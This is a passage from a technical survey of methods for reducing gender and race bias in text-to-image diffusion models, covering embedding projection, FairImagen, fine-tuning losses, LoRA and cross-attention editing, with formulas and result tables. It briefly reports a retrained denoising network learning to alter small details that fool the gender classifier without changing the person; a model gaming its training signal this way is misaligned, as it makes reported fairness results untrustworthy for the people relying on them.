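The result depends heavily on which vectors go into A. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* that the embedding of "a photo of a male doctor" contains the profession as well as the sex. Suppose "male doctor" is (1, 4) and "female doctor" is (−1, 4). These two vectors span the whole plane, so removing both leaves (0, 0) and erases the profession along with the sex. Removing only their difference, (2, 0), leaves (0, 4), which still contains the profession.

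Even a well-chosen direction covers only one attribute. In *WRING Out The Bias*, Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026) warn that projecting one concept out of embeddings like CLIP's can strengthen biased associations with concepts the debiasing didn't target.

### The calibrated projection of debiasVL

Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, introduced the method known as debiasVL. They started with P₀, built from short prompts such as "a photo of a male". A few prompts give only a rough estimate of the right directions, so they added a correction based on pairs of prompts that differ only in the group, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". If zᵢ and zⱼ are the embeddings of one pair and S is the set of pairs, the calibrated projection is

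P\* = P₀ · (I + (λ/|S|) · Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀ)⁻¹

The inverse shrinks an embedding along the directions in which the pairs differ, and a larger λ shrinks it more. With a single pair that differs by (1, 0), the inverse divides the embedding's first number by 1 + λ. The embedding (3, 4) becomes (1.5, 4) at λ = 1 and (0.3, 4) at λ = 9.

For image generation, Chuang and colleagues dropped P₀ and kept only the inverse, because they wanted to balance the biased information rather than eliminate it. With this version, they sought a vector that stays close to the original embedding but is about equally similar to both prompts in each pair. They computed one matrix from 80 professions and tested it on 20 others with Stable Diffusion 2.1, generating 100 images per profession.

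The matrix worked well in the embedding space, but the images changed far less. For the 20 new professions, the average distance between the male and female versions of a prompt fell from 0.54 to 0.16. The fairness discrepancy for sex, according to CLIP's labels, fell only from 0.412 to 0.354, equivalent to moving from a 79–21 split to 75–25. People who labelled a smaller set of images found a somewhat larger change, from about 83–17 to 76–24. For race, the distance fell from 0.69 to 0.26, but the discrepancy fell only from 0.528 to 0.455.

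### Why a neutral embedding does not balance the images

Projection came to image generation from work on word embeddings and classifiers, where removing information is closer to the goal. A classifier that receives no information about a person's sex can't base its decision on sex, but a generator still has to draw a particular person when the prompt doesn't specify one.

A generator can still favour men after projection removes gender information from the prompt embedding, as a simplified model shows. Let s be the embedding's position on an axis from female to male, and let u be the contribution of the starting noise, which follows a standard normal distribution. The generator draws a man whenever s + u is greater than a threshold b, which depends on its weights. With s = 1 and b = −0.5, it draws men 93% of the time. Projection sets s to 0, which lowers the share to 69%. To draw men and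 women equally often, the generator would need an embedding at s = −0.5, on the female side of the axis.

Projection can also increase bias in this model. An embedding that starts at −0.5 gives equal shares of men and women, and removing its gender component raises the share of men to 69%. This may be why debiasVL increased gender bias in a test by Shen and colleagues. The threshold also seems to vary between professions, since nurses needed a stronger adjustment than carpenters in Sambandham and Schön's tests.

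Lian and colleagues compared several removal methods on Stable Diffusion 2.1, generating 100 images for each of 34 occupations. Their own method removes only the differences between group prompts, and by design leaves a little of them in place. SFID, another of the methods, finds the dimensions that best predict the group and sets them to neutral values. They used BLIP-2, a vision-language model, to count the men and women in the images. The last column shows how often the generator drew the right sex when the prompt named one. Human raters judged this on the five prompts that the images matched worst.

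| Method | Discrepancy | Equivalent split | CLIP similarity | Right sex when named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.479 | 84–16 | 0.328 | 75.4% |
| Plain projection | 0.396 | 78–22 | 0.197 | 53.4% |
| Calibrated projection | 0.415 | 79–21 | 0.207 | 56.6% |
| SFID | 0.411 | 79–21 | 0.226 | 67.2% |
| Lian and colleagues | 0.397 | 78–22 | 0.242 | 74.6% |

The four methods remove gender information in different ways, but all produce nearly the same split, well short of balance. Plain projection removed so much that when a prompt specified a man or a woman, the generator produced the requested gender only slightly more than half the time. The remaining bias may be smaller than the table shows. When people labelled images of the five occupations with the highest measured bias, the split improved from about 91–9 to 70–30 with each of the four methods.

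*LightFair* (2025) compared the gender bias of text embeddings with that of the resulting images for six occupations on Stable Diffusion, and concluded that the denoising network amplifies the bias. The comparison is unreliable because distances between text vectors and distances between averaged image vectors aren't on the same scale.

In *FairFlow*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Stable Diffusion 3 three times from the same noise, with a neutral prompt, one that named the stereotypical group and one that named the opposite group. In this generator, text and image attend to each other, so the text vectors keep changing as the image forms. The neutral prompt's vectors quickly moved towards those of the stereotypical prompt and stayed there. Chen and colleagues argue that the emerging image feeds its bias back into the text. If so, an embedding cleaned before generation could pick up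 the bias again. But the neutral prompts in this test had not been debiased, so their embeddings may have leaned towards the stereotype from the start. Repeating the test with a projected embedding would show how much of the drift comes from the generator.

*LightFair* also argues the other side, that the denoising network shows very little bias when the text embedding is unbiased. However, its example is a prompt that specifies the group. The embedding of such a prompt contains plenty of gender information, so the example shows that generators follow instructions but doesn't show that they choose evenly without them. A comparison of 80 occupations provides better support, since occupations with more biased embeddings also had more biased images. The embedding clearly matters, but removing its bias still leaves the generator's own default, which need not be an even split.

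### FairImagen

FairImagen (Fu et al., NeurIPS 2025) combines projection with a step that restores some group information. It doesn't require training the generator, only a small set of prompts with group labels, such as "a lady playing computer" and "an Asian man holding a phone".

The text encoder turns each of these prompts into a pooled embedding. Fair PCA, a variant of principal component analysis (PCA), then decides which directions to keep. Ordinary PCA keeps the directions along which the embeddings vary most. Fair PCA also penalises directions that separate the groups. It looks for a matrix P, whose columns are perpendicular and of length 1, that minimises

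−Tr(PᵀΣP) + λ · ‖BP‖²

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, so the first term is larger for directions with high variance. Each group has one row in the matrix B, equal to the sum of that group's embeddings. If the program first subtracts the overall average from each embedding, each row points from that average towards one group, and the second term measures how much of this difference remains.

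Suppose the embeddings have a variance of 9 along a gender axis and 4 along an axis that separates activities, and only one axis can be kept. Ordinary PCA keeps the gender axis. Fair PCA keeps the axis with the lower objective value. If λ is 5 and the group term is 2 for the gender axis and 0 for the activity axis, the gender axis gives −9 + 5 × 2 = 1 and the activity axis gives −4, so Fair PCA keeps the activity axis. At λ = 1, the gender axis gives −7, so Fair PCA would keep it instead.

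When a user enters a prompt, the program multiplies the prompt's pooled embedding and each of its token vectors by PPᵀ. This discards more than the group directions, because P keeps only a limited number of dimensions. Fu and colleagues tried keeping between 200 and 2,000. Keeping fewer generally improved fairness but made the images look worse and match the prompt less closely.

Projection alone tended to produce overly neutral people. In one pair of example images, a firefighter had a beard with the noise step and a smooth, less distinctive face without it. For each group g, the noise step computes a direction ν, the group's average embedding minus the overall average. It also records how far each labelled prompt from that group extends along ν, and picks one of these values, δ, at random. The new pooled embedding is

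e″ = e′ + ε · δ · ν

where ε sets the overall size of the noise. The token vectors receive no noise.

Adding this "noise" has the same form as adding a demographic direction with a random steering strength. The balance should therefore depend on how often the program picks each group, which Fu and colleagues don't specify.

### How much of the gain comes from the noise

An ablation, which tests a method by replacing or removing parts of it, gives a rough answer. The fairness score is normalised so that 1 means equal shares.

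| Variant | Gender fairness | Prompt match | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, with δ drawn from the labelled prompts | 0.455 | 0.808 | 0.567 |
| Average δ instead of a random one | 0.432 | 0.788 | 0.472 |
| Group direction with a random sign | 0.258 | 0.760 | 0.542 |
| Same shift for every image | 0.242 | 0.757 | 0.541 |
| Random noise unrelated to the groups | 0.167 | 0.758 | 0.560 |
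| Fixed noise unrelated to the groups | 0.258 | 0.763 | 0.538 |
| No projection | 0.136 | 0.817 | 0.631 |

Most of these fairness scores are multiples of 1/66, as 11 professions with 12 images each would produce. If that was the sample, one profession changing from all men to an even split would raise the score by 0.09. The two variants with unrelated noise differ by that much, so only the large gaps are meaningful.

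In a similar small test, the unmodified generator scored 0.076, projection with unrelated noise scored 0.17 to 0.26, and the full method scored 0.455. Between half and three quarters of the full method's gain therefore appeared only when the noise followed the group directions. This split is approximate because the test did not include projection without noise.

The score without projection is more likely to be low because noise of this size was too weak to overcome the original embedding's bias than because both parts are essential. Embedding Arithmetic balanced the sexes in most of its tests without any projection.

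Fu and colleagues also varied the amount of noise for firefighters from −5 to 15. Negative values gave mostly men and large positive values mostly women, but the change began slightly above zero. They attribute this offset to a majority of men in the labelled prompts. It would also occur if the generator produced male firefighters by default.

### Gender and race together

To balance gender and race at once, FairImagen treats each combination of the two as a group. Two genders and three races give six groups, such as "Asian women" and "Black men". Fu and colleagues compared this with putting the separate gender and race groups into one projection, and with running a gender projection and a race projection one after the other.

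| Approach | Gender fairness | Race fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.076 | 0.136 |
| One projection, separate groups | 0.227 | 0.345 |
| Two projections in sequence | 0.106 | 0.345 |
| One projection, combined groups | 0.429 | 0.325 |
| Hard prompts | 0.652 | 0.482 |

They attribute the result to the information each projection loses, but the noise step may matter more. Sambandham and Schön found that the direction for "Black female" is close to the sum of the directions for "Black" and "female". If that also holds here, combined groups span almost the same directions as separate ones, so projection removes almost the same information either way. But the noise changes with combined groups, and can push an image towards a specific combination.

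### The comparison on Stable Diffusion 3

For the main test, Fu and colleagues generated 12 images for each of 100 professions with Stable Diffusion 3 and used DeepFace to count the demographic groups. They tuned each method on 20 other professions. Prompt match (scaled CLIP similarity) and image quality (MUSIQ) come from the gender test. The last four columns give fairness scores from separate tests for race, for gender and race together, and for age.

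| Method | Gender | Prompt match | Image quality | Race | Joint: gender | Joint: race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.167 | 0.785 | 0.574 | 0.193 | 0.163 | 0.193 | 0.165 |
| Hard prompts | 0.732 | 0.766 | 0.586 | 0.444 | 0.690 | 0.478 | 0.210 |
| Request to avoid bias | 0.292 | 0.755 | 0.601 | 0.266 | 0.287 | 0.304 | 0.202 |
| SAL | 0.217 | 0.779 | 0.602 | 0.262 | 0.182 | 0.214 | 0.193 |
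| CDA | 0.547 | 0.772 | 0.549 | 0.358 | 0.362 | 0.270 | 0.195 |
| TBIE | 0.350 | 0.782 | 0.567 | 0.366 | 0.400 | 0.286 | 0.403 |
| SDID | 0.507 | 0.776 | 0.553 | 0.370 | 0.223 | 0.256 | 0.253 |
| SDID-AVG | 0.315 | 0.783 | 0.562 | 0.361 | 0.352 | 0.280 | 0.368 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.270 | 0.769 | 0.528 | 0.214 | 0.320 | 0.235 | 0.170 |
| FairQueue | 0.197 | 0.809 | 0.621 | 0.118 | 0.057 | 0.340 | 0.318 |
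| FairImagen | 0.560 | 0.771 | 0.541 | 0.389 | 0.537 | 0.320 | 0.412 |
| FairImagen, T5 encoder | 0.572 | 0.768 | 0.533 | 0.386 | 0.480 | 0.310 | 0.450 |
| FairImagen, OpenCLIP encoder | 0.573 | 0.767 | 0.534 | 0.387 | 0.482 | 0.311 | 0.450 |

SAL and TBIE remove group directions. SAL finds these directions using the covariance between embeddings and labels, and TBIE uses a PCA of gendered words. SDID, as implemented here, adds the difference between a gendered and a neutral prompt embedding. SDID-AVG computes the neutral point by averaging over the groups. CDA swaps gendered words to create balanced examples.

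FairImagen's gender score of 0.560 corresponds to an average split of about 72–28, compared with 92–8 for the unmodified generator. This score is better than it looks, because a coin toss would score only about 0.77 on sets this small. FairImagen slightly reduced prompt match and image quality. The methods that only remove information scored much lower, with SAL at 0.217 and TBIE at 0.350, while SDID, which only adds a direction, reached 0.507. This fits the ablation, which found that most of the balance comes from pushing images towards groups.

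FairImagen's lead over the other methods that edit embeddings is clearest when gender and race are combined. For gender alone, it beat CDA by 0.013, which is less than the typical variation in its own score between random seeds (0.024). For race alone, SDID came within 0.019 of FairImagen.

### Hard prompts did better

Hard prompts, which name the group, gave the best balance in every test except the one on age. In the gender test they scored 0.732, equivalent to a split of about 63–37. Their images scored higher for quality than FairImagen's (0.586 against 0.541), and the two methods matched the prompt almost equally well. The true balance of the hard-prompt images may be better than their score indicates. If DeepFace mistook 27% of the women for men, a perfectly even set would score 0.73, and DeepFace's error rate on women was higher than that in Doh and colleagues' test.

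Fu and colleagues reply that hard prompts take time and labour because each image needs a manually designed prompt, and so treat the result as an upper bound. This objection is weak for their own test, because all the prompts were about professions and a few lines of code can put "male" or "female" before the name of a profession. FairImagen also takes manual work, since someone has to write and label prompts that name the groups.

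The objection is stronger for free-form prompts, but language models can now do much of that work. *Training-Free Bias Mitigation by LLM-Assisted Bias Detection and Latent Variable Guidance* (Sakurai, Koyama and Sato, 2025) uses one to detect likely biases in a prompt, then weights the groups according to a chosen distribution. Fu and colleagues cite an earlier version of this work as a model for their hard prompts, though they describe these as designed by people.

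Automatic rewriting doesn't always reduce bias. In *KG-FairDiff* (2026), GPT-4o rewrites a prompt up to five times using about 1,200 stored facts about stereotypes and cultures. Average gender bias per prompt fell from 0.14 to 0.06 on one fast version of Stable Diffusion but rose from 0.09 to 0.13 on GPT-Image-1. The method asks GPT-4o for more inclusive wording but doesn't assign groups in fixed proportions, and one rewritten prompt specified a middle-aged man. A program that alternates between group names avoids this problem.

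Two results make a better case for FairImagen. It mostly kept generating men for prompts such as "the Pope", where alternating hard prompts added women. It also scored 0.412 on age, compared with 0.210 for hard prompts. The age result needs checking with another classifier, because hard prompts for "young" and "old" had worked well on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and age is hard to judge from a face.

### Are the rival methods really the originals?

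The low scores of ITI-GEN and FairQueue are weak evidence of how those methods perform on the generators they were built for. Fu and colleagues describe ITI-GEN as extracting CLIP embeddings from images and adding them to the prompt embedding, but the original ITI-GEN appends learned tokens to the prompt. If the description matches the code, they tested a different method. If it is just loosely worded, the tokens still had to work with Stable Diffusion 3's three text encoders instead of one. ITI-GEN's score of 0.270 means a split of about 86–14, far from the near-equal shares it produced on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

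FairQueue seems to have hardly taken effect. Its gender score was close to the unmodified generator's, and it had the best prompt match and image quality in the gender test. Stable Diffusion 3 has no separate cross-attention step, which would explain the weak effect.

*Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, the source of SDID, learns vectors inside the denoising network. The version in this test instead adds a vector to the prompt embedding, which makes it closer to Embedding Arithmetic. The comparison also leaves out debiasVL, the best-known projection method for this task.

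*KG-FairDiff* includes a rerun of FairImagen on Stable Diffusion 3, in which average bias per prompt hardly changed, falling by 0.0001 for gender and 0.0003 for race. These numbers are weak evidence, because others in the same comparison can't be right. The reported changes in KL divergence and in the effective number of racial groups together imply that the images covered more than eight groups, but the classifier has only seven.

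## Fine-tuning the generator or its text encoder for fairness

Even when a prompt embedding contains no gender information, the generator has to depict a person, and its weights determine how often that person is a man. Fine-tuning can change this proportion so that ordinary prompts produce men and women in more equal numbers. The starting noise still determines the person's sex in each image. Unlike ITI-GEN and Embedding Arithmetic, fine-tuning doesn't require a program to pick a group for each image.

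### What developers retrain and what they ship

Stable Diffusion 1.5 has about 860 million weights in its denoising network and 123 million in its text encoder. Fully retraining either part produces a large file that replaces the original. Most fairness methods change far fewer weights.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a weight matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

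W′ = W + BA

A typical matrix in CLIP's text encoder has 768 rows and 768 columns, or 589,824 weights. With a rank of 50, B is 768 × 50 and A is 50 × 768, so training only has to learn 76,800 numbers. *LightFair* trains 3.69 million numbers in total, which is what four such matrices in each of the encoder's 12 layers would need. At two bytes per number, these fit in a file of about 7 megabytes, compared with 1.7 gigabytes for the denoising network. Someone who already has Stable Diffusion 1.5 can add the small file and later remove it to get the original model back. Shen and colleagues released their trained adaptors for this use.

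Unified Concept Editing rewrites the cross-attention weights that turn the prompt embedding into keys and values, so deploying it means distributing new versions of those matrices. Fair Mapping leaves the text encoder and the generator unchanged and adds a small trained network between them.

In all these methods, training fixes the proportions. Unlike ITI-GEN, a fine-tuned model needs another round of training for a new target.

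### Balancing a batch of images

Shen and colleagues compute their loss on a batch of images because a bias toward male doctors, for example, can't be detected from a single picture. They use 24 images per batch when they balance men and women. The model being trained generates the batch from a single prompt, such as "a photo of the face of a doctor, a person". A face detector finds the largest face in each image, and a classifier estimates the probability that it belongs to a man.

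The program then assigns each image a target, "man" or "woman", so that the batch would become balanced with as little change as possible. This is an optimal transport problem. If pᵢ holds the classifier's probabilities for image i, and each target u is (1, 0) for a man or (0, 1) for a woman, the program looks for the ordering σ of the targets that minimises

Σᵢ ‖pᵢ − u_σ(i)‖

Suppose four images have male probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the targets are always two men and two women. An image with male probability m is at distance √2 · (1 − m) from "man" and √2 · m from "woman". Assigning "woman" to the last two images gives a total distance of √2 × (0.05 + 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.6) = 2.19, while assigning it to the first two gives 3.46. The best assignment therefore makes "woman" the target for the two least masculine faces, although the classifier labels all four as men.

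Shen and colleagues draw each image's target independently from the desired distribution, like tossing a coin for each image, instead of fixing the split at two and two. They solve the assignment for every possible draw and average the results. The image at 0.95 gets the target "man" unless all four tosses come up "woman", so the probability of that target is 15/16. An image counts towards the loss only if one target has a probability of at least 0.8.

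| Male probability | Target with a fixed split | Probability of target "man" over random draws | Role in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Man | 0.94 | Trained towards "man" |
| 0.90 | Man | 0.69 | Left out |
| 0.80 | Woman | 0.31 | Left out |
| 0.60 | Woman | 0.06 | Trained towards "woman" |

This makes the loss less sensitive to chance imbalances. In a batch of 24, the ten most masculine faces get the target "man", the ten most feminine get "woman", and the loss ignores the four in between. If a fair generator happens to produce 14 men and 10 women, the loss doesn't push any face toward the other gender. A fixed target of 12 and 12 would push two of the men toward "woman", and would keep making such corrections however fair the generator became.

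The alignment loss is the cross-entropy between the classifier's probabilities and the targets. Each image that counts adds −ln of the probability of its target class. In the example, the image at 0.95 adds 0.05, and the image at 0.6, which shows a man but has "woman" as its target, adds −ln 0.4 = 0.92. Dividing the sum by the four images gives a loss of 0.24.

Two further losses limit the side effects. The first compares each generated image with the one that a frozen copy of the original model produces from the same noise, and it grows as the CLIP and DINO similarities between the two images fall. Its weight is 8 when the person in the original model's image already has the target sex. When the sex has to change, the weight drops to 1.6 outside the face and 0.32 on the face, so the face can change more than the rest of the image. The second loss compares each generated face with the most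 similar one in a collection of real photographs, to keep the faces realistic.

### The exploding gradient

Reducing these losses requires the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would change the finished image. The gradient is difficult to compute because the same network runs at about 20 denoising steps, each starting from the previous step's output.

A simplified version with two steps shows the problem. Starting from the noise z₂, the program computes

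z₁ = z₂ − a · ε(z₂)

z₀ = z₁ − a · ε(z₁)

where ε is the predicted noise and a is the step size. A change in a weight θ affects both predictions directly. It also affects the second prediction indirectly, because z₁ has changed:

dz₀/dθ = −a · ∂ε(z₁)/∂θ − a · (1 − a · ∂ε(z₁)/∂z₁) · ∂ε(z₂)/∂θ

The bracket measures how a change in z₁ carries through the last step. With 20 steps, the term for the first step contains the product of 19 such brackets. If each bracket multiplied a change by 1.5, their product would be about 2,200. The terms for the first, noisiest steps would then be much larger than all the others, and the gradient would vary enormously from one image to the next.

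Shen and colleagues tested the exact gradient on a simpler task, adjusting a learned prompt to make the output resemble one fixed image. After 1,000 rounds of training, the loss hadn't fallen.

Their adjusted gradient replaces every product of brackets with 1 and gives all the steps equal weight:

−Σₜ ∂ε(zₜ)/∂θ

This treats the noisy image at each step as fixed. It keeps the direct effect of a weight on every prediction, but leaves out how a change at one step alters the images that later steps receive. The result is not the true gradient, so following it is not guaranteed to reduce the loss, though it did in the test. Dropping the products was enough to make training work, and weighting the steps equally made it more stable.

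Training still takes a lot of compute. Balancing men and women, with prompts for 1,000 occupations, took about 48 hours on eight A100 graphics cards, compared with five minutes on one card for ITI-GEN.

### Which part to train

The alignment loss can train any part of the model. In most experiments, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the text encoder with LoRA, but they also tried training the denoising network and a prefix of five learned tokens. Training any one of the three reduced the gap between the shares of men and women from 0.67 to between 0.22 and 0.24. Training the prefix leaves the generator frozen, so the loss works for learned embeddings as well as for fine-tuning.

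Training the denoising network damaged skin texture in some images. In others, the classifier assigned one sex but the person looked like the other. The network had apparently learned to alter small details that change the classifier's answer without changing the person. The similarity scores fit this explanation. Turning a man into a woman should visibly change a picture, but images from the retrained denoising network stayed closer to the originals than those from the retrained text encoder, with a CLIP similarity of 0.90 against 0.77. Shen and colleagues recommend training the text encoder or the prompt instead, because this makes it harder to manipulate individual pixels.

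They also extended the training prompts to sports, personal descriptions and more elaborate scenes. A single model could reduce bias for all of these at once, but it seemed to generate more people with a blend of male and female features.

### Editing cross-attention with a formula

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, change the weights without gradient-based training. Each cross-attention layer has one matrix that turns the prompt embedding into keys and another that turns it into values. For each matrix, they choose a set E of concepts to edit and a set P of concepts to preserve, and look for new weights W that minimise

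Σ over E of ‖W·cᵢ − vᵢ\*‖² + Σ over P of ‖W·cⱼ − W_old·cⱼ‖²

Here cᵢ is the embedding of a concept such as "doctor" and vᵢ\* is the output it should produce after the edit. The second sum penalises any change in the output for the preserved concepts. Since both sums are quadratic in W, a formula gives the minimum directly:

W = (Σ over E of vᵢ\*cᵢᵀ + Σ over P of W_old·cⱼcⱼᵀ) · (Σ over E of cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ over P of cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

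The inverse exists only if the embeddings span the whole space, so Gandikota and colleagues add the coordinate axes to the preserved set. This also discourages large changes in general. TIME, an earlier method, used only this general restraint.

The preserved set matters because similar concepts have similar embeddings. Suppose embeddings have two numbers, "doctor" is (1, 0), "teacher" is (0.8, 0.6), and the edit should raise a single output for "doctor" by 1. The smallest change adds (1, 0) to the weights, which also raises the output for "teacher" by 0.8. If "teacher" is in the preserved set, the solution adds (1, −1.33) instead, and the output for "teacher" stays the same. But the output for a word at (0.6, 0.8) that is in neither set falls by 0.47.

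For debiasing, the desired output is

vᵢ\* = W_old · (cᵢ + α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + …)

where a₁ and a₂ are the embeddings of words such as "male" and "female". When the fit is exact, the edited weights respond to "doctor" as the old weights would respond to "doctor" plus a demographic direction. The edit therefore builds the direction into the model, with a separate steering strength for each profession.

Embedding Arithmetic pushes some images towards men and others towards women. Unified Concept Editing applies the same shift to every image of a doctor, so it has to find the strength at which the random noise alone produces an even split of men and women. In the simplified model used earlier to explain projection, that shift moves the embedding to −0.5, which cancels the generator's own bias towards men.

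Gandikota and colleagues find the strength by trial. They generate test images, count the groups with CLIP, and set each α to

α = η · (desired share − current share)

where η is a step size. If 90% of doctors are men and η is 1, "male" gets −0.4 and "female" gets +0.4. If this lowers the share of men to 70%, the next round adds a further −0.2 and +0.2. The pseudocode in the paper has the subtraction the other way round, which with a positive η would strengthen the majority, so this is probably a misprint. Once a profession comes within five percentage points of the target, it moves from the edited set to the preserved set, and the loop continues until no professions are left to edit.

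The final models were less balanced than this stopping rule suggests. Across the professions in the main test, the average deviation was equivalent to a split of about 61–39. Counsellors started at about 53–47, close enough to go straight into the preserved set, but ended at about 70–30. Edits to other professions may have shifted the counsellor split, since the formula penalises changes to preserved concepts but doesn't prevent them. Small sets of test images could also have caused professions to leave the loop too early or stay in it too long.

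Solving the formula takes less than a minute, though the loop also has to generate test images in each round. Editing professions doesn't remove bias that enters through other words. In the original model, the prompt "person" produced 50% men, while "successful person" produced 88%. Even if the edit balances the images for "doctor", they could become unbalanced again when the user adds an adjective.

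### Equal distances to pictures of men and women

In *LightFair*, Han, Xu and colleagues fine-tune the text encoder with LoRA but don't compute gradients through the denoising steps. They use the generator to make pictures from prompts that name a group, such as "male doctor" and "female doctor", encode the pictures with CLIP's image encoder, and average the vectors for each group. Training adjusts the text encoder until the embedding of the neutral prompt "doctor" is equally close to both averages.

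If sᵢ is the cosine similarity between the neutral prompt and the centre of group i, and s̄ is the average over the k groups, the main loss is

L_odds = √[(1/k) · Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)²]

If the similarities are 0.30 to the men's centre and 0.24 to the women's, their average is 0.27 and the loss is 0.03. The loss is zero when the two similarities are equal. A second loss equalises how well "male doctor" matches the pictures of men and "female doctor" the pictures of women, so that neither sex gets better images. A third keeps the neutral prompt close to the centre of all the pictures. Han and colleagues also use an attention step to emphasise the person in each picture, because desks and uniforms could otherwise influence the centres.

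The proof that equal distances give equal shares assumes that the probability of each group depends only on its distance from the prompt. It therefore doesn't cover a generator that favors one group even when the distances are equal, which is the problem that limits projection. The loss also compares one vector for the whole prompt with one vector per image, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.5 receives a separate vector for each token. Changing the encoder affects both the prompt vector and the token vectors, but balancing the prompt vector doesn't necessarily balance the token vectors.

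The experiments support these doubts. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the main loss alone reduced the gap between men and women only from 0.70 to 0.67, which Han and colleagues attribute to overfitting. A prompt can also become equally distant from both centres by moving away from doctors altogether, and the third loss prevents this. Adding the other two losses reduced the gap to 0.45, and emphasising the person lowered it to 0.34. In the main test, the full method reduced the gap from 0.73 to 0.30, equivalent to a 65–35 split.

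The balanced encoder did not seem to even out the numbers of men and women by producing more androgynous people. Among 100 images of doctors, the classifier gave a male probability between 0.45 and 0.55 to six before training and five after. This range is narrow, so the test would miss many faces that people find ambiguous.

To protect image quality, Han and colleagues use the original encoder for the first quarter of the denoising steps and the retrained one for the rest. LoRA makes this easy, because the program can encode the prompt once with the added matrices and once without them. Switching too early put stray objects in some images, while switching late left the bias about as high as in the original model. FairQueue delays ITI-GEN's tokens in almost the same way.

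Separately trained LoRA files can also be combined. When Han and colleagues loaded one for gender and one for race together, the average gap between the six gender-and-race groups fell from 0.29 to 0.14 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. This weakens the objection that every new combination of attributes needs its own training run.

### A trained layer after a frozen encoder

Fair Mapping falls between editing embeddings and fine-tuning. In *Fair Text-to-Image Diffusion via Fair Mapping*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) freeze both the text encoder and the generator, and train a small linear network M that changes the prompt embedding before it reaches the generator. If f is the embedding of "an image of a doctor" and fⱼ is the embedding of the same prompt with group j named, M outputs v = M(f) and vⱼ = M(fⱼ).

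The loss has two parts. The first is the average squared distance between each embedding before and after the mapping, which preserves the meaning of the prompt. The second is the standard deviation of the distances from v to the group embeddings vⱼ. If v is 2 away from "male doctor" and 4 away from "female doctor", the average distance is 3 and the standard deviation is 1. A factor λ balances the two parts.

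Without the first part, the network could reach a perfect fairness loss by mapping all three prompts to the same point, and the generator could no longer distinguish "male doctor" from "female doctor".

These losses require only text, so training needs no images or classifier, but it also gets no information about what the generator draws. Li and colleagues found that occupations with more biased embeddings tended to have more biased images, which suggests that changing the embedding should help. But as with projection, an embedding halfway between two groups doesn't guarantee that they appear equally often in the images. When a user enters a prompt, a detector checks whether it needs the mapping, so prompts without likely bias can reach the generator unchanged.

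Whether this counts as fine-tuning depends partly on where one stores the numbers. If M amounts to a single matrix, applying it to the embedding and then computing the keys gives

W·(M·f) = (W·M)·f

A developer could therefore multiply M into the key and value matrices of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and get the same images without an extra layer. Keeping M as a separate layer makes it easier to switch off, which the detector relies on.

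### Fine-tuning transformer-based generators

These four methods were developed on early versions of Stable Diffusion, where the text embedding stays the same while the image forms. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, text and image attend to each other, so the text vectors change from layer to layer. This is a problem for Unified Concept Editing, whose formula needs a fixed embedding as input. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), the formula applies to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections, but joint attention replaces the separate cross-attention step.

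LightFair needs a text encoder that shares a space with an image encoder, as CLIP's does. FLUX uses both CLIP and T5, and T5 has no matching image encoder, so LightFair could retrain only the CLIP encoder. In a preliminary test with a transformer-based version of Stable Diffusion, Han and colleagues reduced the gap only from 0.33 to 0.29. However, this model was less biased than Stable Diffusion 1.5 to begin with, and its final gap was almost the same.

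Shen and colleagues' loss depends less on the architecture, since it needs only finished images, a classifier and a usable gradient. The main obstacle is that a larger network takes more computing resources to run and train. Chen and colleagues argue that this makes weight updates impractical for large deployed models. They also say that each new fairness target needs more training and a separate version of the model, and that the changes may damage unrelated abilities. Separate versions are less of a problem with LoRA, because a provider can keep one copy of the generator and several small files. Chen and colleagues' own method leaves FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 frozen and adds learned directions inside a few layers.

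Older generators remain common in this research partly because they make comparisons easier. For text-to-image generation, *Debias Anything* (2026) tests its new debiasing method on Stable Diffusion 1.5, following earlier protocols to reuse their published results.

Reinforcement learning is another way to train newer models. It needs only a score for each finished image, so it can avoid differentiating through the denoising steps, and thus avoid the exploding gradient. Flow-GRPO applies it to flow-matching models, the family that includes FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* uses it to make the output more diverse. If a classifier supplies the score, however, the generator could still learn to raise the score without changing the person, as the retrained denoising network did in Shen and colleagues'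 experiment.

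## Learned embeddings and fine-tuning compared on bias, fidelity and cost

When experiments compare a learned embedding with a fine-tuned generator, the two methods usually also differ in their training signal and prompts, and each often runs on the generator that suits it. The cleanest evidence comes from Shen and colleagues, who used the same loss to train different parts of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

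### One loss, different parts of the generator

The table gives the gap between the shares of men and women, averaged over 50 occupations not in the training set. The last two columns compare each image with the one the unmodified generator makes from the same noise.

| Part trained | Gender gap | CLIP similarity to original | DINO similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | – | – |
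| Five learned tokens | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Text encoder (LoRA) | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Denoising network (LoRA) | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Text encoder and denoising network | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The five tokens did about as well as LoRA in either network, with only 3,840 trained numbers compared with LoRA's millions. The differences of 0.01 are not meaningful, because the gap varied so much between occupations that each average is uncertain by 0.02 or 0.03. Training both networks together probably helped. Its score of 0.17 is not far from the 0.10 or so expected from a generator that chose at random with equal odds for each of the 60 images per occupation. The images matched their prompts equally well in every version.

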